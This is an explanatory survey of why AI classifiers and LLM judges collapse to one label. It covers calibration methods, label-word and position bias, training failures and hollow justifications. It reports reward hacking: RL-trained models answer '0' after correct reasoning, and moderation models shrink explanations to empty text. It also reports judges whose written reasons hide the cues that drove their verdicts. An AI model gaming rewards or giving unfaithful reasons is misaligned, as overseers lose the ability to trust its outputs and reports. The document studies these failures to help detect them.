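The score of 30.9 is close to the 33.3 that a constant answer earns on two equally common labels. Without examples, the blank may have pushed GPT-J into single-label bias on these tweets instead of removing it.

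Random words don't solve the problem with paired texts. Zhou and colleagues found that random words also gave a misleading estimate on the question-and-sentence test. They suspect that the model finds accidental connections between two strings of random words.

### When a correction causes the collapse

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense used a deliberately absurd example to show how label length and calibration interact. They gave Llama 3.1 8B an enthusiastic product review, the usual five sentiment labels and, as a sixth label, the opening of Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. The table gives the probabilities of three of the six labels.

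| Label | Raw | Adjusted for length | Divided by blank | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive (correct) | 0.13 | 0.20 | almost 0 | 0.81 |
| Positive | 0.86 | 0.39 | almost 0 | 0.14 |
| Dickens passage | almost 0 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The passage is so long that its raw probability is tiny for any input, including a blank one. Dividing by its tiny probability for the blank input produces a huge score, so the passage ranks first. Adjusting for length before dividing avoids this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call the combination normalized contextual calibration.

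The same thing seems to have happened with ordinary labels. Without examples in the prompt, division by the blank gave all five of their models a macro F1 of exactly 10.0% on a test with four equally common news topics, and exactly 1.0% on a test with 14 equally common categories. A constant answer on K balanced labels has an F1 of 2/(K + 1) on the label it uses and 0 on the rest, so its macro F1 is

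2 / [K(K + 1)].

This is 10.0% for K = 4 and 1.0% for K = 14. Within each test, the models almost certainly gave every input the same label. On the news test, that label was probably "Science and Technology", the only one longer than one token. Zhao and colleagues' original method reads only the first token of each label, so these scores are evidence against only the extension to whole labels.

With five examples per prompt, the combined correction's average macro F1 over eight tests was 6.9 to 8.8 points higher than the next-best method's. But it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the four news topics from 83.8% to 78.0%. The five examples covered all four topics, which may have left little bias to remove. A correction can make a working classifier worse, so an evaluator should compare scores with and without it on labelled cases.

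### Using the batch as its own reference

Batch calibration, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, needs no blank. Like Guo and Yuan's check for a fixed offset, it subtracts the average score from every score. For two labels, with s(x) as the log-odds for case x and M cases in the batch, the corrected score is

s(x) − (1/M) Σ s(xᵢ).

If the evidence averages zero over the batch, the average score equals the offset, and subtracting it from each score leaves only the evidence. The method needs no extra calls to the model, and an evaluator can keep a running average as cases arrive. On 13 classification tasks with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, it had the best average performance among the corrections that Zhou and colleagues compared.

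Subtracting the average score gives the wrong correction when the evidence in a batch does not average zero. Suppose the model with an offset of +2 scores 90 safe and 10 unsafe replies, with evidence spread evenly from 0 to 1.5 for the safe replies and from −1.5 to 0 for the unsafe ones. The average evidence is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the average score is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 instead of 2 labels every reply with evidence below 0.6 "unsafe". All 10 unsafe replies are now labeled correctly, but 36 of the 90 safe replies are labeled wrongly. Balanced accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.80, while accuracy falls from 90% to 64%. In a batch with no unsafe replies, the correction would label half of the replies unsafe.

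A compromise is to remove only part of the estimated offset. The system in *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) divides by the running average raised to the power 0.75, which subtracts about three quarters of the offset in log-odds. In the example with 90 safe replies, that would subtract 1.95, which happens to leave almost no error. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies, it would subtract only 1.5, and a third of the unsafe replies would still pass as safe. According to the report, the correction lowers accuracy when one label is far more common than the others. The value 0.75 was chosen by testing against correct labels, and anyone who has such labels can also use them to set the cut-off directly.

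### Twenty pairs of label words

The most detailed recent evidence on offsets comes from Guo and Yuan's study of label collapse. It includes three diffusion language models, which start with an answer made of blanks and fill it in over several rounds: LLaDA, LLaDA-Instruct (a version of LLaDA trained for chat), and iLLaDA (trained from scratch on other data). It also includes two ordinary language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, which write from left to right.

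The prompts had no instructions, only 4 to 30 labelled sentences and a new sentence to label. Guo and Yuan used 200 new sentences in each condition. The sentences came from film reviews or from a set of safe and unsafe requests. Some label words were arbitrary, such as "circle", so the model had to learn their meaning from the examples. The table gives the percentage of answers that used the first word of each label pair when the prompt had eight examples with alternating labels. The correct figure is 50.

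| Label pair | LLaDA | iLLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama 3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle/square | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| kind/cruel | 100 | 48 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| strong/weak | 49 | 48 | 47 | 59 | 48 |
| positive/negative | 89 | 50 | 90 | 91 | 88 |
| yes/no | 46 | 48 | 57 | 100 | 100 |
| safe/unsafe | 35 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The rows for kind/cruel and strong/weak use the same film reviews and examples, and differ only in the label words. Four of the five models gave almost constant answers with one pair, but none did with the other. This is good evidence that label words alone can create a large offset.

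Some combinations strongly favored one label regardless of the number or order of the examples. With four or more examples, iLLaDA answered "unsafe" every time in all 51 conditions, and Qwen3.5 answered "safe" in at most 3% of cases in each of its 24 conditions. The models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions.

In other combinations, the order of the examples determined which label the model favored. LLaDA-Instruct answered "cat" for 82% to 100% of cases when the examples alternated between "cat" and "dog", but for at most 17% when all the "cat" examples came first. Recency bias may explain the second result, but it doesn't explain all of the study's results, because in several combinations with alternating labels the models moved away from the label of the last example.

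The model's leaning before it saw any examples matched the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases, so much of the offset seems to come from the label words. A preference for common words doesn't fully explain this, because the more frequent word won in only 7 of the 14 cases where the two words' frequencies differed clearly. Examples can also reverse the initial leaning. Without any, iLLaDA slightly favoured "safe".

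### Which corrections worked?

Batch calibration evened out the labels in all 45 collapsed combinations. Calibration with blanks did so in only 16 and disrupted 2 of the 41 previously healthy combinations. Calibration with random words from the cases also fixed 16. Subtracting the score that the same case received without any examples fixed 4 and disrupted 5.

Calibration with blanks often failed because the blank's score captured too little of the offset. If the average score is 4 and the blank scores 2, subtracting the blank's score still leaves an offset of 2, which can outweigh the evidence. Guo and Yuan divided the blank's score by the average score for the 38 most extreme combinations. Where the ratio was below 0.55, calibration with blanks worked in none of the 18 cases.

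The gap was wider on a set of news stories with four topic labels, where batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed conditions and blanks repaired 49. However, the test sets had equal numbers of each correct label, which suits batch calibration best. Guo and Yuan treat batch calibration as a way to diagnose an offset, not as a fix for a working system.

With the labels "true" and "false", the diffusion model LLaDA-Instruct's scores were right in 65% to 94% of cases after a single pass, but after the full series of rounds it answered "true" in 69% to 99% of them. The later rounds hid information that the model had at the start. Guo and Yuan tried correcting the scores during the rounds, but this fixed only 4 of 96 conditions. With four labels, the mismatch between single-pass scores and final answers appeared in only one of 2,901 conditions, so it may not be typical of diffusion models.

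All the models in the main experiments are small, and a real judge's prompt would explain the task, so the exact rates are weak evidence about large current models. The results for "yes" and "safe" are still a reason to test the label words, since evaluators use both.

### High scores on meaningless questions

NonsenseQA, a test in *ABCD*, removes all the evidence. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of random words with four random options, one of which is randomly marked correct, so a model should score 25%. The prompt also contains five answered examples of the same kind.

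The experiment then moves the correct option to the same position in every example and test question, which is A in one run, B in the next, and so on. A model that copies the letter from the examples gives the same answer every time and scores 100%, so high accuracy here is a sign of the bias. The table shows average scores for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Letters as labels (%) | Dashes as labels, option written out (%) |
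|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.4 | 26.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 40.3 | 30.4 |

GPT-OSS referred openly to the examples' answers in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B, which averaged 66.7%, did not mention them but followed them anyway. (The paper's text puts accuracy in the original, unmoved order at about 25% for every model, while its table lists figures as high as 99.4%. The averages in the table work out as averages of four runs, one per position, so the column headed "original" probably holds one of the moved runs.)

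Copying the pattern is arguably sensible when a question has no meaning and every example has the same answer, but it becomes a concern when it affects real questions. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options, moving the answers in both the examples and the questions raised Nemotron 3 Nano's accuracy from 63.9% to as much as 94.4%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose only from 84.2% to 88.3%. This fits the additive model, in which an offset changes fewer verdicts when the evidence is strong.

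*ABCD* proposes replacing the letters with identical dashes and asking the model to write out its chosen option, which software then matches to the closest option in the list. The last column of the table shows the results. The model no longer has a letter to copy, but each option still has a position in the list, which may explain why GPT-OSS still scored more than twice the chance level. Unlike the calibration methods, this method doesn't need access to probabilities. It added about 3% to the running time in one test.

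Longer reasoning may also help. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found more severe position bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and almost none when models reasoned at length before answering. NonsenseQA suggests a limit, because its prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-OSS used that reasoning to find the pattern in the examples.

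## How can training teach a model to ignore the input?

Training, like the prompt, can bias a model toward one label. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a penalty or raise a reward. Sometimes a model scores best by giving every input the same answer, so it can learn to ignore the input even when the training software works correctly.

### The base rate as the best guess

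Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 replies, 800 safe and 200 unsafe, and nothing the classifier can detect in a reply has any connection with its label. The usual penalty, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over the cases. Since the classifier cannot tell the replies apart, it does best by giving all of them the same probability q of being safe. The loss is then

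L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.8. Predicting the base rate therefore gives the lowest loss, 0.50, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.93 at q = 0.99. A classifier that outputs the more probable label then returns "safe" for every input. In log-odds, it has learned a constant offset of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the input doesn't change it.

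The constant answer also gives the best accuracy. It is right 80% of the time, while a program that called a random 80% of the replies safe would be right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

A weak signal may not change the verdicts. Suppose a third of the replies contain an insult, and 40% of those are unsafe, compared with 10% of the others. A classifier that learns this lowers its loss to 0.44, but it still gives every reply at least a 60% chance of being safe, so it labels them all "safe". A different cut-off would make the verdicts reflect the difference between the two groups. If there is no signal, training on equal numbers of each label does not help. The classifier then settles near q = 0.5, with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and a slight accidental bias towards one label decides which it returns.

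### Failed BERT runs

Training can fail to find a signal that is in the data, so a loss stuck at the base-rate level does not prove that the signal is missing. This often happened with BERT, a 2018 language model that developers fine-tuned (trained further) to make classifiers. The same data and settings could produce a good classifier or a useless one, depending on the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) defines a failed run as one whose final accuracy is no higher than always choosing the most common label would give.

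RTE tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Always choosing the more common label gives an accuracy of 53%, but the standard recipe averaged only 50.9% over 25 seeds. In ten failed runs, the training loss stayed close to ln 2 throughout, as it would if the model gave each label a probability of one half for every pair.

The cause was in the gradients, which measure how the loss changes as each weight changes and are used to update the weights. In a failed run, the gradients almost vanished in BERT's lower layers, and only the top layers kept changing. By the end of training, the gradients in a successful run were nearly 100 times larger than those in the failed run.

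Other researchers had attributed failed fine-tuning runs to small datasets, or to BERT forgetting what it learned in pre-training. When Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each, many more runs failed. But when they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full data, only one of 75 runs failed. Forgetting also occurred in successful runs, though to a lesser degree.

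Their remedy was to take smaller steps at the start and train for longer. Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, normally includes a correction that multiplies the step size at step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

This factor is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.80 at the thousandth. BERT's original recipe omitted the correction. Mosbach and colleagues restored it and trained for 20 passes over the data instead of 3. The table shows the average over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

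| Test and score | Standard recipe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy (%) | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC, F1 (%) | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA, Matthews coefficient × 100 | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

On MRPC and CoLA, the best seeds scored about the same under both recipes, so the higher averages came mostly from fewer bad runs. BERT is long out of date, but retraining with another seed or more steps is still a useful check. If some runs succeed on the same data, the data contains enough signal to learn the task, and the constant answer is a failure of optimisation.

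### Table rows turned into text

Collapse can also follow a change in how the inputs are represented. *Data Curation Matters* uses survey records to predict whether working adults in the US earned more than $50,000 in 2018. It compares conventional classifiers trained directly on the table of records with the same classifiers trained on embeddings, using the same training settings for both. To make an embedding, software rewrote each person's record as text, and a language model converted the text into a list of 4,096 numbers.

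All the training data came from California. With embeddings from one language model, 34 of 96 settings for small neural networks produced a classifier that gave the same label to everyone, or nearly everyone, in both California and Puerto Rico. With embeddings from three other language models, the counts were 12, 33 and 31. None of these settings had produced such a classifier on the original table.

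*Data Curation Matters* treats collapse as a sign of poor embeddings. But other settings produced working classifiers from the same embeddings, so the cause may instead be that settings suited to the short rows of a table are wrong for a list of 4,096 numbers. Collapse also occurs without embeddings. In one comparison, random forests, which combine many decision trees, collapsed under 26 settings on the original table and only 11 on the embeddings.

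Most of the people in the Puerto Rico data earned less than $50,000, so classifiers that gave this answer for everyone were among the most accurate there. Researchers sometimes plot each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data, hoping to find a straight line that lets them predict one from the other. The classifiers that gave everyone this answer all landed on the same point, because their accuracy in each place was the share of people there who earned less than $50,000. These identical points made a line appear to fit well, although the other classifiers' points didn't follow one.

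### When filtering leaves only one kind of target

A developer can make a training set lopsided by cleaning it. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to state how confident it was in its answers to trivia questions. Before this training, the model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, although only 57.2% of its answers were correct.

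For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and set a target confidence, from 5% if none was correct to 95% if all ten were. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, the original plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct. But the model had answered 963 of these correctly all ten times, so 87% of the targets were "95%". As in the 80/20 example, this made "95%" the best single output for any question.

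The model already gave a constant answer before training, and training preserved it. After training, the model gave near-maximum confidence 98.4% of the time. Its stated confidence also became worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509.

Cacioli then removed the filter, which brought back 893 questions, most of them with a target of 5%. On 1,000 new questions, the retrained model gave 95% for 498 and 5% for 494. It was right 77.1% of the time when it gave 95% and 22.3% when it gave 5%, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets, but with the targets assigned to questions at random, had an AUROC of 0.501, so varied targets helped only when they matched the questions.

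The original model already contained much of this information, since a probe of its internal activations predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.805. The successful version needs repeating because it was an unplanned follow-up on one small model and lowered answer accuracy to 49.7%. Even so, counting the labels again after filtering takes almost no effort.

### Rewards for agreement

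Reinforcement learning can favour a constant answer even without fixed labels. To train a model on problems that have no answer key, some developers sample several answers to each problem, treat the most common one as correct and reward every answer that matches it. This rewards agreement even when the answer is wrong. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn the reward by answering "0" to every maths problem, because "0" would then be the most common answer and every answer would match it.

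They also present a proposition about how this reward affects a model's answers to a single question. Let y* be the model's most likely answer, and p its probability. If the reward always goes to y*, then p converges to 1 under idealised training, whether or not y* is correct.

The idealised model has a separate adjustable score for every possible answer, and a higher score means a higher probability. The reward is 1 for y* and 0 for everything else. If η is the size of a training step, each step changes the scores by

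- +η p(1 − p) for y*
- −η p q for any other answer, where q is that answer's probability.

The score of y* always rises and the other scores always fall, so p keeps growing. The published proof concludes that log p converges to 0 because it keeps rising and cannot exceed 0, but a rising quantity can level off below its upper bound. The conclusion still holds, because if p levelled off below 1, the score of y* would still rise by at least some fixed amount at every step. It would then grow without limit while the other scores fell, so p would approach 1, which is a contradiction.

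This kind of training could destroy useful information in a judge's probabilities. If a judge returns "safe" for every reply but gives "safe" a lower probability when the reply is dangerous, a higher cut-off could separate the dangerous replies from the harmless ones. The idealised training would push all of these probabilities toward 1, so a higher cut-off could no longer do this.

The proposition does not show that one answer will spread to every question. A model that became certain of "Paris" for one question and "7" for another would satisfy it. In a real model, all questions share the same weights, so training on one can change the answers to others, but the proof does not cover this. The proof also assumes that y* wins every vote, which may not happen with a small sample, and it leaves out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

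### The answer "0" to unrelated problems

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw a model start giving the same answer to different questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on science problems and rewarded it for matching the most common of 16 sampled answers. Its accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps.

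At step 846, the model correctly calculated that making a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, but it gave 0 as its final answer. In another problem, it derived the correct formula, τ₀/k, for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance that grows with speed, and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because the other sampled answers were also 0. Rahman and colleagues say the model does this whatever the problem, but they support the claim with these two examples, not a count.

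The reward depended only on the final answer, so nothing in it discouraged the model from reasoning correctly and then answering 0. (Reinforcement learning can also shrink the explanation itself.)

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematics, improved under the same kind of reward and stayed stable on maths problems. With Llama 3.2 3B, the reward rose while accuracy on maths fell. But the base version did improve under majority voting if Rahman and colleagues first trained it on worked solutions, and it improved more if they had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. This is probably because agreement is a better guide to correctness when the most common answer is usually right to begin with. However, the study's standard run was 496 steps, which would have been too short to show the collapse of Qwen2.5-3B.

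### Why a collapsed model stays collapsed

Rahman and colleagues used GRPO, a common training method that compares the answers sampled for the same question. Each answer with reward r gets an advantage,

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If all eight answers in a group are "0", they all earn a reward of 1, so the numerator of each advantage is zero. The denominator is zero too, so software usually adds a tiny constant to it. Each advantage is then zero, and the group's rewards don't change the model.

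Now suppose seven of the eight answers are "0" and one is the correct 68.4. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each "0" has an advantage of 0.38 and the correct answer has an advantage of −2.65. Training therefore makes the correct answer less probable. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model counteracts this, and its weight was just 0.001 in these experiments.

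Developers often remove questions for which every sampled answer earns the same reward. Rahman and colleagues did this before training, keeping only the problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This saves computation at the start but doesn't help if the model collapses later. Removing the comparison between answers within a group might not help either, because a method that simply reinforced rewarded answers would keep reinforcing "0". Training stalls in a similar way when a constant judge supplies the reward, because every answer gets the same score.

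Zhang and colleagues propose a different reward, which favours answers that the model already finds most probable partway through its reasoning and adds a bonus for varied reasoning. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this method scored 68.2% on a 500-problem maths test, two problems more than majority voting, which scored 67.8%. The method can also reward constant answers. Under its formula, a group of identical answers gets the highest possible consistency score, because there is no rival answer for the reasoning to support. The method therefore relies on the bonus for variety to keep the answers from becoming identical.

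### Does the risk shrink with size?

The base-rate argument is arithmetic, so it applies to models of any size, but a larger model may find a signal where a smaller one finds none. For agreement rewards, the collapses that Rahman and colleagues describe under majority voting occurred in models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so they don't show how likely collapse is in the largest current models.

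Zhang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with majority voting. It scored 78.2% on the same maths test, the same score as when they trained it with GRPO and the correct answers. Agreement can therefore be a useful reward, at least for a limited period of training. A larger model's most common answer is probably right more often, which should delay or prevent a collapse. But a model of any size can still earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, and agreement can rise whether or not accuracy does. To check that accuracy is improving, a developer needs to measure it during training on some problems with known answers.

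## Why does the justification sometimes come back empty, and what does that show?

A judge that marks every reply safe may also leave its reason blank, or write "The reply follows the guidelines" each time. An empty or formulaic reason has several possible causes, so it does not by itself confirm that the judge ignores the replies.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The prompt asks for the verdict first, or makes the reason optional | Reasons become specific when the prompt requires them before the verdict |
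| Software cut off or discarded the text | The raw replies contain a reason, or stop at the length limit |
| Training rewarded only the label | Earlier versions of the same model wrote fuller reasons for the same prompt |
| The verdict doesn't depend on the case | The verdict stays the same in every format, even when the deciding fact changes |

Several of these can be true at once, and lost text is the cheapest to rule out.

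A correct verdict can also come with an empty reason. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) use the term "hollow convergence" for correct answers whose reasoning skips essential steps or can't be checked. They gave four sets of questions to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and used a larger model to classify the answers. Before compression, the rate ranged from 15.9% to 32.0% across the models. It was close to zero on arithmetic problems, where a model can hardly avoid writing out the intermediate sums, and highest on multiple-choice questions about logic and science.

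Hollow answers are hard to find automatically. The best detector based on surface features of the text had an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for flagging every output if 32% of them were hollow. Human annotators also found the category difficult. Two of them disagreed on 21 of 300 outputs, always about whether a correct answer had enough reasoning behind it.

### When the verdict comes before the reason

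Most language models write from left to right, so the order of the fields in a reply matters. Write x for the case, v for the verdict and r for the reason. The two possible orders are

- verdict first: P(v | x) × P(r | x, v)
- reason first: P(r | x) × P(v | x, r).

When the model writes the verdict before the reason, the reason can't affect the verdict. The reason may still be accurate, but the model has to choose a label without first writing out any analysis. A developer can create this order accidentally by placing a "verdict" field above a "reason" field in the form the model fills in.

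*From Cloud to Edge* (2026) describes this problem in a system that assesses pothole risk. An image-reading model filled in a form with fields for the class and its reasoning. With the class field first, its answers clustered in one class and Cohen's kappa was 0.093. With the reasoning field first, the model used all three classes and kappa rose to 0.152. The field order therefore explains part of the model's preference for one label, but a kappa of 0.152 is still poor.

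Asking for the reason first doesn't always improve a judge's verdicts. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), six image-reading judges rated answers to questions about pictures. Their average rating of wrong answers rose from 0.555 to 0.619 when they reasoned before the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained themselves first with judges that gave only a verdict. Without explanations, most judges did worse on the easier set of questions. On the harder set, weaker models often did much worse, but a few of the strongest did as well or slightly better.

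### Rewarding only the label

The most direct evidence that training can lead a model to give an empty justification comes from Meta. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide whether online content broke a policy. Each model wrote its reasoning, then filled in a short form with true or false. The simplest version of the training rewarded the model only for a correct final label.

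Under that reward, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many became very brief or meaningless, followed by just "true" or "false". Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model earned the reward without doing what its developers wanted. They do not name the model in this run, but their other experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3 8B.

A careful analysis and a single word earned the same reward if the label was right, so the reward did nothing to keep the explanations long. That alone doesn't explain why they got shorter. The training also had no penalty for drifting from the original model, and such a penalty might have slowed the change.

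The rate of factual errors in the explanations also fell during training, but this measurement is misleading. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the explanations getting shorter, because a shorter text contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

They tried two additions to the reward. One favoured explanations within a target range of lengths. For the other, another model or a human checked the reasoning against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether it compared two profile pictures correctly. All versions also rewarded the correct output format. The table shows the results on one of their moderation tasks.

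| Model | Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Correct label | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | Label and length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | Label, length and rubric | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Correct label | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Label and length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Label, length and rubric | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

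The length reward didn't change the F1 of Qwen3 8B, so longer explanations aren't enough to improve the verdicts. The rubric seems to have helped both models, although the margins of error are wide. For Qwen3 8B, the 95% interval for F1 was 0.41 to 0.58 with the simplest reward and 0.51 to 0.71 with the full one.

The verdicts in this table were not constant, since a constant answer would have a recall of 0 or 1. But the table may not come from the run in which the explanations shrank, and the study does not report how often the model gave each label in that run. The study is therefore good evidence that rewarding labels can empty the justification, but not that an empty justification comes with a constant verdict.

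*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows how a model can learn from a single example to skip its reasoning. In the experiment, a model trained repeatedly on one geometry problem and was rewarded only for the correct final answer, 40. The study's default model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The problem was hard for the model, so few responses earned the reward, and one of those that did gave the answer with no working. Training then made such responses more common.

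The average response fell from 510.7 tokens at the first step to 45.7 at step 58, with most of the drop in the first 20 steps. Accuracy fell later, from 65.0% to 48.4% on 500 maths problems and from 39.8% to 25.3% on a set of competition problems, so the model had needed at least some of the reasoning it stopped writing. But it still got almost half of the 500 problems right, which would be impossible if it had answered "40" to all of them. As in the moderation study, the explanations collapsed but the answers still depended on the input.

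Shorter responses are not always a sign of damage. In the same study, training on easy problems also shortened responses but usually preserved or improved accuracy. A developer who sees explanations getting shorter during training should check the accuracy and label shares before deciding whether anything is wrong.

### Stock reasons that look varied

Training can also produce reasons of normal length that would fit any case. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*, a study of models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as planning, mathematics and web navigation. A model with template collapse words its reasoning differently each time it sees the same input, but the reasoning barely changes from one input to the next.

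Entropy can separate these two kinds of variety. If X is the input and Z the reasoning, then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z | X) is how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls toward zero. An estimate of mutual information correlated at 0.39 with the models' final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.14.

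Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to inputs for which all the sampled answers earn nearly the same reward. The model then learns almost nothing from the rewards, as with a group of identical answers under GRPO. But training usually includes two other terms, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a bonus for varied output. These still act on every input in the same way, and they gradually remove the differences between the model's responses to different inputs. The researchers propose updating the model only on inputs whose answers earn clearly different rewards, which improved results on all the kinds of task they tested.

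This mechanism could affect a judge in training if most of its cases are so easy that every sampled verdict is correct. It can't fully explain why the explanations shrank in Meta's training, because that training did not use the drift penalty.

### Fluent reasons for a biased answer

A detailed justification doesn't prove that the model based its verdict on the case. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where exactly one answer is "yes". Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time.

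For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash said that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also said no, because "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered "no" to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times. In other cases, models changed facts instead, such as a film's release date.

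Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on had the answer it leaned away from.

By this definition, 13.5% of GPT-4o mini's 4,834 pairs were unfaithful, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models are now old, and none of them gave the same answer to every question. The result is still relevant to single-label bias because the models argued for their answers without revealing a preference for one label, and a reader who saw only one question from each pair could easily have missed it.

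It is less certain that the preference caused the arguments. A change in wording may lead a model to recall different facts, which then produce a different answer. However, Arcuschin and colleagues found that they could partly predict the bias from the model's internal activations before the model wrote any reasoning.

Experiments that plant an irrelevant cue in the prompt give clearer evidence about causes, because the experimenter controls the cue. In the best-known early example, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that when a biasing feature of the prompt influenced a model's answer, the model rationalised the answer without acknowledging the feature. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result and a later one, in which models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

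Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Each judge chose the better of two texts and then gave a short reason. The researchers labelled one text as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels. The shift in the table is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text when its label changed from 1950 to 2025. The last column shows how often the reasons mentioned the dates.

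| Judge | Texts | Shift (points) | Reasons that mention the dates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 32 | 57 |
| Qwen3-235B | Creative writing | 29 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Creative writing | 71 | 0 |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices depended heavily on the dates, but it never mentioned them in its reasons. Qwen3 often mentioned them for factual answers, and the dates influenced its verdicts about as much as they influenced GPT-4o's. There were only 100 pairs of each kind of text, so small differences between judges mean little.

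A justification that leaves out a cause of the verdict may also be incomplete rather than false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes this objection to experiments with planted cues. It applies well to the judges here, because the prompt asked for a concise justification, and a judge writing one sentence may omit something that influenced it. Either way, someone who audits a judge by reading its justifications would miss the influence.

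### Quoting both sides and choosing one

A judge can also find the relevant evidence and then give a verdict that doesn't reflect it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested judges that decide whether a set of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. The prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of its use, but four recent judges still gave a one-sided verdict on 21% to 48% of the 150 claims whose correct label was "conflicting".

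Xu then gave each judge the same claims and evidence in a new conversation, without its earlier verdict, and asked whether the evidence contained both support and refutation. The judge had to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra quoted both sides for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly given a one-sided verdict, the two judges reported conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, so they weren't simply finding conflict everywhere. The other two judges often failed to report conflict even for claims they had labelled "conflicting", so Xu drew no conclusion about them.

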